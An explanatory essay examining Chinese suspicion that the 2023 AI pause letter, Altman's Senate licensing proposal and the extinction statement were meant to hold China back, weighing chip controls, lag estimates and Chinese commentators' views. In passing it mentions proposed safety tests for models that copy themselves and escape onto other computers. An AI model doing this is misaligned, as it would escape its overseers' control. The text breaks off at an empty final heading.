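# Chinese Suspicion That the 2023 AI Pause and Extinction Calls Were Meant to Hold China Back

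## The 2023 calls and where Chinese AI stood when they came

Over ten weeks in the spring of 2023, researchers and technology executives in the West made three widely reported appeals about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Thousands of people signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, urged the United States Senate to require licences for the most capable systems. Leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies then signed a one-sentence statement putting the risk of human extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

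The callers all gave safety as their reason. According to some accounts, commentators in China suspected that they really wanted to preserve the American lead or hamper Chinese developers. This competitive-motive reading differs from the catch-up objection, which holds that China must not slow down because it is behind. A person can make that objection while believing the callers were sincere. Judging how plausible the suspicion was requires knowing what the callers asked for and what position Chinese developers were in at the time.

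### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the press reported on it a week later. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565.

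The signatories called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". They said governments should impose a moratorium if the pause could not "be enacted quickly". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general, only to step back from a race towards ever larger models.

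Besides the six-month pause, the letter called for new regulators, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and the "oversight and tracking" of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. These proposals drew less notice than the pause.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered the institute's critics on 31 March. It explained that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train at that scale, and that a limit could take the form of a threshold on the total computation in a training run. To the worry that a pause would let other countries catch up, it replied that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system and that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" That reply suits readers who fear losing a lead, but it tells readers in a country trying to close the gap that the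 gap would remain after the pause.

Neither text mentions China, and the body of the letter names no country at all. The letter's only link to China is its list of signatories, which includes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the prominent names. Taken literally, the request restricted OpenAI most, because OpenAI had already reached the proposed ceiling of GPT-4's level, while a laboratory with a weaker model could have kept training until it got there.

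### Altman's licence

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his opening statement, he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy later pressed the witnesses for concrete rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as tests of whether they can copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results.

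He was less definite about where to draw the line. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the computing power that goes into a model would be the easiest measure, but that he preferred to define the line by abilities, such as changing people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted it high enough to spare small companies, open-source projects and individual researchers. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he meant future systems, on the way to artificial general intelligence, and not the models that existed then.

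Altman did not support the pause letter. He said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to begin in the next six months, but he objected to a "calendar clock pause" and preferred audits and standards that a model must meet.

The pause letter did not mention China, but the subject came up repeatedly at the hearing. Senator Lindsey Graham told Altman that Congress would never get this right without doing "something about the China part of it", and Altman answered that some controls would need to apply globally. When Senator Peter Welch asked what perils a new agency might bring, Altman said that "America has got to continue to lead" and warned that regulation might slow American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, rejected a moratorium on similar grounds, saying "We have adversaries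 that are moving ahead."

In his opening statement, Altman had already told the senators that powerful AI had to be developed with democratic values and that "this means that US leadership is critical". A Chinese reader who suspected that the safety advocates cared about the American lead could find one of them saying so under oath. But Altman did not present the licence he proposed as a means of holding China back. He brought up China as a reason to keep American rules from becoming too heavy, and an American licence would have burdened American companies first, including his own.

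According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), the licensing body could be American or global. Six days after the hearing, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI argued for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. It would inspect the most advanced systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. Such an authority would oversee Chinese laboratories as well, and the company proposing it was the leader in the field.

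### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The statement calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It mentions no deadline, limit on training or institution. The organisers said they hoped it would "open up discussion", as experts found it hard to voice their gravest concerns.

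The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk mentions no country. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) refers to China only in its list of notable signatories, which includes "AI professors from Chinese universities". In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that mitigating the risk "will require global action" and pointed to the cooperation that had reduced the danger of nuclear war.

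The extinction statement obliged nobody to do anything, so a reader who suspected a competitive motive would struggle to find one in its wording and had to look at who had signed it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies Chinese developers were trying to catch. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told the Senate that America must lead.

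### Chinese AI in the spring of 2023

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and no Chinese company had a public model at GPT-4's level. Baidu, which runs the country's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March, two days after GPT-4 came out and six days before the date on the pause letter. It showed recorded demonstrations and at first gave access only to invited users. SenseTime presented its model on 10 April, Alibaba on 11 April and the speech-recognition company iFlytek on 6 May. iFlytek aimed to match ChatGPT, which was older and weaker than GPT-4, by October. Chinese journalists soon called the rush the "war of a hundred models". Company heads, including Zhou Hongyi of the security firm 360, spoke openly about the lag.

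The calls to slow down came just as Chinese companies were starting to speed up their AI work. Most of these companies released their first chatbot after the pause letter.

They were also running short of the best chips. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department had sharply widened its export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools sold to China. Sellers now needed a licence for any chip that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The second threshold matters because large models are trained on thousands of chips that must constantly share results. The thresholds covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the processors on which most leading laboratories depended. Nvidia then designed the A800 and later the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to stay under the limit.

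On 17 October 2023 the department closed that route. It stopped judging chips by the speed of their links and instead used their total performance and their performance per unit of area, which brought the A800 and H800 under control too. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. All three calls of 2023 came between two rounds of American restrictions on computing power, which the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to track and Altman thought the easiest basis for a licence.

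Washington imposed the chip controls, citing the chips' military uses. Private individuals wrote the pause letter and the extinction statement, neither of which refers to the controls. A Chinese reader could still connect them, because the American government was limiting how much computation China could buy, and prominent people, many of them American, now proposed to limit how much anyone could use. Chinese officials already called the controls containment, their word for American policy meant to block China's rise.

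### Anquan, and the audience of a warning

Language added a complication, because Chinese has a single common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The word is used for workplace safety, network security and national security, and the usual phrase for "AI safety" also means "AI security". Context often makes the meaning clear, but not always.

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text and images. The measures would require providers to submit to an *anquan* assessment before offering a service to the public. English translators usually write "security assessment", though "safety assessment" would be equally literal. The regulator plainly had more in mind than technical accidents, since the same draft required generated content to reflect socialist core values. A speaker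 who endorses AI *anquan* may be thinking of machines that escape human control or of hostile foreign powers, and translating the word as "safety" can make the speaker sound closer to the extinction statement than he was. A Western appeal for AI safety, once translated into Chinese, also uses the same word as discussions of national security, where it is normal to ask whose security is at stake.

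In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues in Copenhagen developed a theory of international relations that covers appeals of this kind. In what they called securitization, a speaker declares that something threatens a group's survival and claims that this justifies exceptional measures. The declaration takes effect only if the audience accepts it.

Taken together, the 2023 calls fit this account fairly well. The extinction statement supplies the threat to survival, which is to all of humanity, and the pause letter supplies the exceptional measure. The audience fits less well. In the textbook case, a government addresses its own citizens, who have at least some reason to think it speaks for them. The speakers in 2023 were mostly Western scientists and executives who claimed to speak for everyone but had no standing in China.

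An audience can reject such a claim by denying the danger, or by accepting the danger and rejecting the remedy, as those who make the catch-up objection may do. It can also question the speaker's motive, which is easier because the doubter needs no opinion on whether advanced AI could kill anyone and only has to point out that the person giving the warning would benefit from it.

Americans raised that doubt too. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline on the extinction statement whether the warning was "a marketing ploy". At the Senate hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, told the senators that a badly designed agency could "keep out the little players" by imposing burdens that only large companies can carry. These suspicions were about companies' sales and market share. In China, the same doubt could extend to the United States, which had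 restricted the sale of chips to Chinese buyers a few months earlier.

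## How a safety call comes to be read as a competitive move

People who doubt a warning because the speaker would benefit from it leave out several assumptions needed to conclude that the benefit was the motive. Those assumptions differ depending on which of the 2023 calls they doubt.

A safety call can be read as a competitive move in at least four ways. A pause might preserve the American lead. Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter, might have wanted time to catch up with OpenAI. Licences might keep late entrants out. Whoever defines the danger might also get to write the rules. These are reconstructions, not quotations from Chinese commentators, because people who voice a suspicion seldom spell out its premises.

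All four end by inferring that because a caller would benefit, he spoke in order to benefit. That inference is weak in any setting. A dentist who tells patients to come twice a year earns more if they do, but the advice may still be good. It is easier to check whether the callers' side would have benefited at all.

### A pause that freezes the lead

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

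1. American laboratories are ahead of Chinese ones.
2. A pause stops every laboratory where it stands.
3. So the gap stays as wide as it was.
4. The callers wanted it to stay wide, and asked for a pause for that reason.

The first premise is true. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States.

The second premise fails under the signatories' own terms, which allowed laboratories below GPT-4's level to keep training. In the spring of 2023, that left them a lot of room. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments published three weeks after the letter, includes an estimate that OpenAI used about eight times as much computation on GPT-4 as Google had used on Minerva, the next largest model. If regulators had set the limit by computation, only OpenAI would have reached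 it.

One figure in the Chinese debate that year was a lag of 24 months behind GPT-4. A laboratory that far behind, working at the leaders' usual pace, would need two years to build a model as good as GPT-4. Without a pause, the laboratory and the leaders advance at the same pace, and the gap stays at 24 months. If the leaders stop at GPT-4's level for six months while the laboratory keeps working, the gap falls to 18 months. Each further month of pause cuts it by another month. Under an indefinite ceiling at GPT-4's level, the laboratory catches up after two years.

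Changing the assumptions changes the result:

| What happens over the six months | Laboratory's distance from the frontier afterwards |
|---|---|
| No pause, both sides work at the same pace | 24 months |
| Pause on systems above GPT-4 | 18 months |
| Same pause, but the leaders recover all the lost progress as soon as it ends | 24 months |
| Every laboratory stops all training | 24 months |
| No pause, and a chip shortage halves the laboratory's pace | 27 months |
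| Pause on systems above GPT-4, and a chip shortage halves the laboratory's pace | 21 months |

China's lag may have been shorter than two years. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. A six-month pause would have cut a seven-month lag to one month, and a laboratory four months behind would have caught up before the pause ended.

Whether other laboratories could eventually catch up depends on how regulators define the ceiling. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained to Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Under the institute's suggested limit on total computation, a laboratory with less efficient methods than OpenAI's could use its whole allowance and still end up with a weaker model. An apparently neutral ceiling could therefore favour whoever got there first, though the effect would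 probably have faded because better algorithms lower the computation needed for a given result every year.

So the freeze version needs something more, and there are three candidates.

One is hidden progress. The pause did not cover AI research in general, so American laboratories could have improved their algorithms, collected data and prepared the next training run. If this let them make up the whole six months the day the pause ended, the gap would be 24 months, the same as with no pause. Hidden progress could therefore preserve a lead through a pause, but it gives nobody a reason to ask for a pause unless the announcement also persuades the Chinese to slow down.

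The prospect of one-sided enforcement may also explain the suspicion. The American government was best placed to impose the moratorium that the signatories wanted as a fallback, and the firms within its reach were American. A pause would hurt Chinese developers only if someone stopped them from training models weaker than GPT-4, which the signatories never proposed.

Many people, though, heard a looser version of the call. Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, described it as a "six-month ban on further development of the technology". Senator Mike Rounds, at a hearing in April, spoke of "a pause in AI development". If everybody stops everything, the second premise is true. Even then the gap stays the same, so a total stop harms a laboratory only if it had been catching up. A laboratory that was closing the gap by a month every three months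 would lose the chance to narrow it by two months during a six-month pause. Chinese companies, which were rushing out their first chatbots, certainly hoped to catch up.

A limit on chips is the strongest candidate, because it widens the gap with or without a pause, as the table shows. Even then, a pause leaves the Chinese laboratory six months closer to the frontier than it would otherwise be. A strategist whose only aim was to hold China back should therefore have wanted chip controls and no pause. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, took roughly that position before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 19 April 2023. He thought a verifiable international pause was "close to impossible" and credited the export controls of October 2022 with at least delaying China's access to high-performance computing.

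The pause campaign's proposals on chips are the best evidence a suspicious reader could produce. In its April brief, the Future of Life Institute urged governments to require a risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of computing power, and to regulate the supply chain so that firmware in the chips could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. The brief discussed American export licences as an existing way to monitor where chips go. It noted, citing a Financial Times report about Chinese AI groups, that companies in the restricted countries had got round the controls by renting computing power from cloud providers, and it called for those providers to check who their customers were.

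The brief as a whole is less one-sided than that passage. The institute objected that export licences applied only to certain destinations, which left large training runs inside the United States unmonitored, and it wanted the checks everywhere. Still, Chinese companies were using one of the loopholes it proposed to close. In February 2024 the institute also advised the Commerce Department on the chip rules. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security*, promoted technical controls built into chips and commented on the chilling of cooperation between the United States and China. This advice would not have eased Chinese suspicion, but it came too late to have prompted it in the spring of 2023.

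### Musk and the race to catch OpenAI

The version about Musk concerns only him and OpenAI, which he helped found and later left. He was behind it in AI development when he signed the letter. On this reading, the letter would stop OpenAI and leave him free to build, so he signed it to buy time, and the letter as a whole served that purpose.

This version explains who benefits much better than the freeze does. A ceiling at GPT-4's level helps everyone below it, including Musk. On 11 April 2023, Meyer (2023), in *China’s strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, relayed an Insider report that Musk had bought some 10,000 graphics processors for a generative AI project at Twitter. Meyer added that this need not make Musk a hypocrite, because the signatories had only asked for a halt above GPT-4 and nobody knew whether the project would go that far. In July Musk announced his own AI company,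 xAI.

The argument fails at the step from Musk to the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (31 March 2023), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, denied that the campaign was an attempt to hinder OpenAI's corporate advantage. He called the theory that Musk was trying to slow down the competition "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had played no part in the drafting and that "This is not about one company." In its published answers to critics, the institute said that its own staff had written the text in consultation with experts such as the university professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and that the other signatories first learned of it when asked to sign.

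A denial from the accused is limited evidence. Reuters also reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, correcting an earlier version of the story that called it the primary donor. The money links Musk to the organisation, but it doesn't show that he chose the letter's timing or wording, or explain why thousands of people who weren't selling a chatbot signed it. Musk may well have had mixed motives, but the letter could still be sincere.

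Tegmark was answering a charge about an American company, so his answer does not address the claim that the letter was aimed at China. The accusation against Musk also contradicts the claim that a pause would lock in the lead of whoever is ahead. If a pause lets those behind catch up, as that accusation assumes, it would let China catch up too. If it instead preserves the existing lead, Musk was acting against his own interests. The same six-month pause could not have both effects on the same race, though different signatories could have had different motives.

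In *Halting AI*, a piece for the Indian outlet Firstpost, the journalist Das (2023) applied the argument about Musk to the Chinese scientists who supported the pause, arguing that they might share his ulterior motive. Chinese companies could not get the latest processors, he wrote, so they would find it extremely hard to build anything better than GPT-4 and stood to gain if nobody else did. His reasoning about the benefit is sound and agrees with the move from 24 months to 18. But the benefit is his only evidence of motive, and two of the four supporters he named worked at universities.

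### A licence that keeps late entrants out

Licensing gives the suspicion stronger support. The argument is that a licence takes time and money to get, that leading companies can most easily spare both, and that an authority can refuse an application. On this view, licensing shuts out late entrants, and the established companies asked for it because they knew it would.

Most of this is ordinary economics, and the senators had it in mind when Sam Altman proposed licensing to them in May. In Hendrix's transcript, Senator Dick Durbin says he cannot recall large corporations pleading with Congress for regulation, and sums up their message as "stop me before I innovate again".

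A licensing requirement favours the leading company more than a pause does. A pause is temporary, and one that capped models at GPT-4's level would stop OpenAI first and would not affect a laboratory two years behind. A licensing requirement is permanent and applies to each company when it reaches the threshold, so by the time a newcomer gets there, the leader has been through the process and knows the officials. Regulators can also treat companies differently. If they approve the leader in three months and the newcomer in nine, a 24-month gap becomes 30 months. If they refuse the newcomer, the gap can grow without limit.

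Altman tried to meet this objection by asking for a threshold high enough to spare small companies. The industry was not united behind him. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A determined critic could find a commercial motive for her position too, since IBM was not building models to rival GPT-4, and could do the same for anyone with a business.

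This argument concerns late entrants in general, and it applies to China only if the licence covers Chinese companies, which an American one would not. Durbin said a new agency might have authority over American corporations but none over what would "bombard us from outside the United States". A company that trained its models in Beijing and sold them to Chinese customers could ignore the licence. The licence would then slow the Americans down while others carried on, as the pause would have done.

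A licensing requirement could apply to Chinese companies in two ways. An international body could issue the licences, which would require Beijing's agreement. The Chinese government could then bargain over the terms, and inspectors would visit OpenAI as well as Chinese companies. Alternatively, a licence could be a condition of buying something Chinese companies need, most obviously chips.

When Durbin asked how any authority could regulate foreign developers, Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He said the idea was workable because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive processors, and the power the United States has over the companies concerned. He saw "paths to the US setting some international standards" that other countries would need to join. No other passage in the 2023 calls comes as close to what the suspicion alleges, because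 it describes a worldwide safety regime in which the United States would use its control of the hardware to get other countries to join.

The passage does not quite confirm the suspicion, because Altman said both that the United States should lead and that the arrangement had to be global to be effective. Gary Marcus, sitting beside him, wanted American leadership of an international agency that would "involve the whole world". A Chinese company that met the standards would presumably have got chips that the export controls denied it. Governance scholars proposed a similar scheme the same year, in which an international organisation would certify countries and its members could refuse to sell specialised chips to those without a certificate. Whether such a scheme is an invitation or a threat depends largely on who sets the conditions for the certificate.

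The licence Matheny proposed was more openly competitive. He wanted rules under which AI tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world, including to our competitors". But he said he worried that others would steal American models and misuse them for cyberattacks, biological weapons or disinformation. His rules would have kept American models away from China but not stopped a Chinese company from training its own.

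Altman's later conduct weakens the theory that licensing was meant as a weapon against China. By May 2025, Chinese models were much closer, so a licence that shut out latecomers would have been more useful to OpenAI than in 2023. Instead, as Hendrix reported, he told senators that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. He still wanted "an American-led version of AI" to prevail over an authoritarian one, according to written testimony quoted by Fortune (2025). On this record, he held on to the goal of an American lead but was willing to give up licensing, which does not help his reputation as a safety advocate either.

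### Whoever defines the danger writes the rules

The last version of the suspicion is that people raised the alarm about AI in order to write its rules, a motive that does not depend on anyone being behind in the technology. A person who says what is dangerous about AI also suggests what a safe system looks like, which tests it must pass and who is competent to run them. In 2023 the people defining the danger were mostly Western, so on this view the rules would suit Western companies and governments.

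American witnesses openly described rule-writing as a contest. Matheny told the Armed Services subcommittee that guardrails were important to keeping the lead, and that being seen as "the beacon for safety" would help the United States win friends and allies. Josh Lospinoso, who runs the military cybersecurity company Shift5, warned that a pause would mean giving up leadership on ethics and norms. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts, noted that China required its models to display socialist characteristics, and thought it would be "highly problematic" if such a system became the world's standard.

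These remarks support the premise that safety rules can give a country an advantage. They are weaker evidence that the pause was meant to hold China back, because all three men opposed the pause or thought it impractical. The people who wanted a pause asked laboratories and independent experts to write shared protocols together, without specifying their countries. The Future of Life Institute proposed the European Union's draft AI law as the starting point for its certification scheme and hoped for a dedicated international body eventually, which makes it harder to read the proposals as a plan for American rule-writing.

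Of the four versions, this one holds up best, partly because it claims the least. It doesn't depend on secret training runs or a conspiracy. A sincere scientist in California will tend to write tests in English, for the dangers that people there discuss, using the models he has at hand. A Chinese developer may reasonably object to rules based on those tests without supposing that anyone meant him harm. Without the claim of a hostile motive, though, the complaint is about representation, and giving Chinese developers a say in the rules would answer it.

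### Each side sure that the other gains

Many influential Americans thought the pause would help China. On 6 April 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed it "because it will simply benefit China". In the same interview, as Prakash reports, he said concerns about AI's dangers could be understated and he wanted everybody together as soon as possible to discuss guardrails. Senator Rounds told the Armed Services subcommittee that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us". Sankar asked what would be different after five months and 29 days, other than "ceding the advantage to the adversary".

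Schmidt was right that a six-month pause would help China, since it would cut a 24-month lag to 18. Rounds overstated the gain, because a competitor two years behind cannot take the lead in six months. A competitor four months behind could, but only by training systems more powerful than GPT-4 while the Americans kept to the pause, and it would then lead by two months.

Rounds and Schmidt opposed the pause, which is evidence against the claim that it was meant to hold China back. They were among the Americans most eager to hold China back, so they should have welcomed a pause with that purpose. Anyone who still believes the claim has to suppose that they misunderstood the pause or only pretended to oppose it.

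The two suspicions cannot both be right about the same pause, since it would either narrow or widen the gap between the two countries. But the two sides were picturing different pauses. Rounds imagined American laboratories stopping while everyone else continued. The freeze version requires Americans to continue in private while Chinese laboratories run short of chips. Each version assumes that one's own side would keep its word and the other would cheat.

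If both governments reason this way, neither will accept a pause it cannot check, even if both believe in the danger and would prefer that everyone stop. Each can then cite the other's refusal as proof of bad faith, though it shows only that the other had the same fear. In 2023, the laboratories that needed checking were American, because a Chinese laboratory 24 months behind GPT-4 could not have broken a six-month ban on larger systems. The signatories' demand that the pause be "verifiable" therefore protected China at least as much as the United States. That changes as the gap narrows. In April 2026, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported Stanford's AI Index finding that the performance gap had largely closed. Laboratories in both countries could now break a similar ban, so both would need checking.

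The American objection also meant that defenders of the pause had to show it would not help China if they wanted support in Washington. The institute tried to do this by replying that six months was too short for others to catch up. In Fortune, Meyer argued that China had just put strict limits on its own chatbots and that Western sanctions had already hamstrung its companies, so he doubted that the threat from China was a solid reason to refuse a pause. A Chinese reader who already connected the pause with the export controls would have found the two linked in Meyer's argument.

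## What Chinese company heads and scholars said against the calls

On 30 March 2023, a day after the pause letter reached the press, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, opposed the pause in a reply on the Chinese social network Weibo. Two state-run newspapers and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post reported his views, and he gave fuller reasons than the other critics they quoted. He did not say that the people calling for a pause wanted to hold China back, though his reply would have been a natural place to raise that suspicion if company heads held it.

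### Zhou Hongyi's two years

According to Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), Zhou expected GPT to start an industrial revolution more significant than the invention of the internet. He argued that China had to catch up because this would dramatically raise productivity and so make countries more competitive. He said Chinese companies, including his own, would realistically need about two years to reach GPT-4's level, so it was "too early to worry about the risks". He added that he worked in security himself and still firmly believed that a lack of development was the greatest risk to security.

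This argument is almost entirely the catch-up objection. Each step is about what China would gain by building the technology or lose by going without it, and none depends on why Musk or anyone else signed.

Zhou contradicted the suspicion on one point. He wrote that he did not think a moratorium would hinder China from developing its own large language models, as Jiang (2023) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*. He then gave the two-year figure, which put Chinese companies well below the proposed ceiling. His view counts against the idea that the letter was a plan to hamper China, because he was one of the people it would have hampered.

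Zhou also thought the danger was real. He predicted that between GPT-6 and GPT-8 the models would develop consciousness and even evolve into a new species, and he said nobody had a definitive answer to the security challenges AI would bring. Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, a report for China Daily, left out that prediction and described him as dismissing the letter's concerns. Global Times kept only a vaguer remark that something beyond human imagination had occurred in GPT's evolution. Readers who relied on those two papers would have thought Zhou saw little to fear.

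Zhou predicted a new species but called worry premature. Those claims are consistent only if the worry is about what Chinese laboratories might cause. A company two years behind GPT-4 will not build GPT-8 any time soon, but if OpenAI built it and lost control of it, the harm would reach China too. The lag delays the danger from Chinese companies but does not protect Chinese people from OpenAI's models. By his own forecast, Zhou had a good reason to want OpenAI to stop.

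Zhou also had a product to sell. 360 had already shown work on large models, and in Tianjin that May he again stressed that China must catch up. In China Daily's *360 Security Group founder*, he predicts that every Chinese city and government department will have its own large model. If likely profit is enough to discredit Altman's licensing proposal, it discredits Zhou's objection too. A better test is whether the two-year estimate was honest, and it probably was, since a company head gains little by telling customers that his industry is far behind.

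Zhou moved away from "too early" before the two years were up. In March 2024 he attended the annual session of China's top political advisory body as a member and said he would propose that the state regulate AI security. 360 collected his interviews in *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访* (2024). In them he called the speed of AI's development unimaginable and warned of significant dangers in its technology, content and ethics, such as deepfake fraud. These are smaller dangers than a new species, and he wanted his own government to do the regulating. Still, he was asking for rules about a year before he had estimated Chinese companies would match GPT-4.

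### The Party phrase behind the argument

Zhou's line about development and security, in the Global Times translation, is almost the same as a long-standing Communist Party saying: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Sheehan (2024) quotes the saying in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He writes that scholars and policy advisers often invoke it when they discuss AI, and that it helps to keep the goal of catching up near the top of the Party's priorities.

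The usual Chinese wording is *bu fazhan shi zui da de bu anquan*, literally "not developing is the greatest un-*anquan*". *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a speaker can use the saying to answer a warning about machines escaping control with a claim about national strength. Zhou seems to have changed the subject only when his words are read in English.

Someone who uses the saying can accept that advanced AI may do terrible harm and still hold that a weak, dependent China would be worse off. That view is plausible for an ordinary risk, such as faulty software in a hospital. It looks much harder to defend for the risk in the extinction statement, because a strong country does no better than a weak one if everybody dies.

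One reply is that Chinese restraint might not reduce the danger. If American laboratories are going to build the dangerous systems anyway, a Chinese company that holds back gives up the benefits and leaves the risk about where it was. That was a reasonable position in 2023 for a country two years behind. It gets weaker as the gap closes, because a laboratory at the frontier does add to the risk, and its restraint would reduce it. The saying stays the same as the gap closes, which makes it useful to people who want to keep building whatever the circumstances.

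The saying also explains much of the Chinese opposition without any suspicion of the West. If professors in Beijing had written the same letter, a reader who thought the pause was an American trick would have had no complaint left, but Zhou could have posted almost the same argument, because it rests on what China needs. Sheehan did not think the saying would crowd out safety work. He expected such work to grow alongside the effort to catch up, as more senior scientists took extreme risks seriously.

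### Objections with little to do with China

Global Times also quoted Jin Xianmin, who researches quantum communication at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Jin opposed the letter, arguing that nobody should call for a halt to technological progress because human civilisation should be able to move forward. He did not accuse the Americans of ulterior motives or, unlike Zhou, appeal to China's position. The letter's signatories had called only for a six-month pause on one class of AI system, not a halt to technology in general.

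Other reports of opposition from the industry name no one. A photo caption in China Daily's editorial *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) reported that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause or slowdown and had promised more work on responsible AI. It dates their statements to the Thursday of Zhou's reply, so his may have been among them. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* (2023) mentions practitioners who criticised the letter for sowing fear about AI's future. Some of them may also have suspected that the letter was meant to frighten people, but the newspaper reported no such claim.

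Yunfeng Zhang, writing for the Chinese business research company EqualOcean, agreed with more of the letter than any of these critics but disagreed about where the danger lies. In *What Should We Really Worry About Facing Large AI Models?*, published on 18 April 2023, he accepted that speed was winning over safety and that slowing down a little was necessary, but he thought the letter "wrong in some important places". He argued that language models are neural networks that produce probable text and cannot become self-aware, so the danger lies in the people who use them. He worried about power concentrating in a few large companies, polluted information, wasted energy, and models that reproduce existing oppression.

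Zhang accuses people of wanting to make as much money as possible while caring little for democracy or the environment, though he leaves it unclear exactly whom he means. He also complains that alarmists make listeners forget that human beings decide to deploy these systems. Critics in the United States were making much the same argument that spring. It is about a conflict between companies and the public, and does not involve China. Zhang even praised OpenAI's policy of releasing weaker models and learning from experience, which suggests he did not think American laboratories were conspiring against Chinese ones.

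Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy doubted that a pause was practical. Its *【中国论坛热词解码】(第87期)专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (2023), published on 7 April in a series that explains topical English terms to Chinese readers, suggests in its introduction that legislation on AI might still be lacking, that it would be very hard to persuade the wider technology community to agree, and that governments were unlikely to act fast. Many Americans who liked the letter also expected the campaign to fail. The first term the instalment explains is "capability overhang", the problem of a system turning out to be more powerful than its makers knew when they released it, which is one of the better technical reasons for caution.

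The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) records answers that Chinese researchers collected in the first week after the call for a pause. One anonymous opinion was that "calling for a pause is just a show" and that six months would change nothing. This implies that the callers did not expect a pause to work, or did not much care, whereas a plan to hold China back would depend on the pause working. The paper's summary of reasons mentions rivalry between nations only once, as a concern of some supporters of a pause, who thought large models dangerous as tools of national competition.

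### Altman's licence

Altman's licensing proposal to the Senate seems to have drawn no comparable reply from a well-known Chinese company head. This is not very surprising, since an American licence would not have covered Chinese companies, and they already faced something similar at home. Sheehan describes how the internet regulator's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes made providers carry out *anquan* evaluations, mainly to stop politically sensitive content from spreading. The draft measures of April 2023 extended the principle to chatbots. If a Chinese executive had denounced official approval of AI models as a way to shut out newcomers, the criticism would also have applied to China's own regulator.

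The concern about monopolies that opponents of licensing raise also appeared in Chinese debate. Zhang had complained about the concentration of power in large companies a month before Altman testified, and some respondents to the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence warned that malicious competition could end in monopolies. Unlike opponents of licensing, these respondents asked for more supervision and legal standards.

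Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, spoke at a technology forum in Beijing on 26 May, ten days after the hearing and four days before the extinction statement. Most of his speech, "Large Models are Changing the World", was about benefits, but he also cautioned against losing control of advanced AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* (2023). Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that promotes work on AI safety, so it had reason to highlight that passage in its headline. Even so, Li's warning counts against the view that Chinese executives regarded such warnings as a foreign weapon, because Baidu had its own chatbot to defend and was short of the best chips.

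### An accusation that is hard to find

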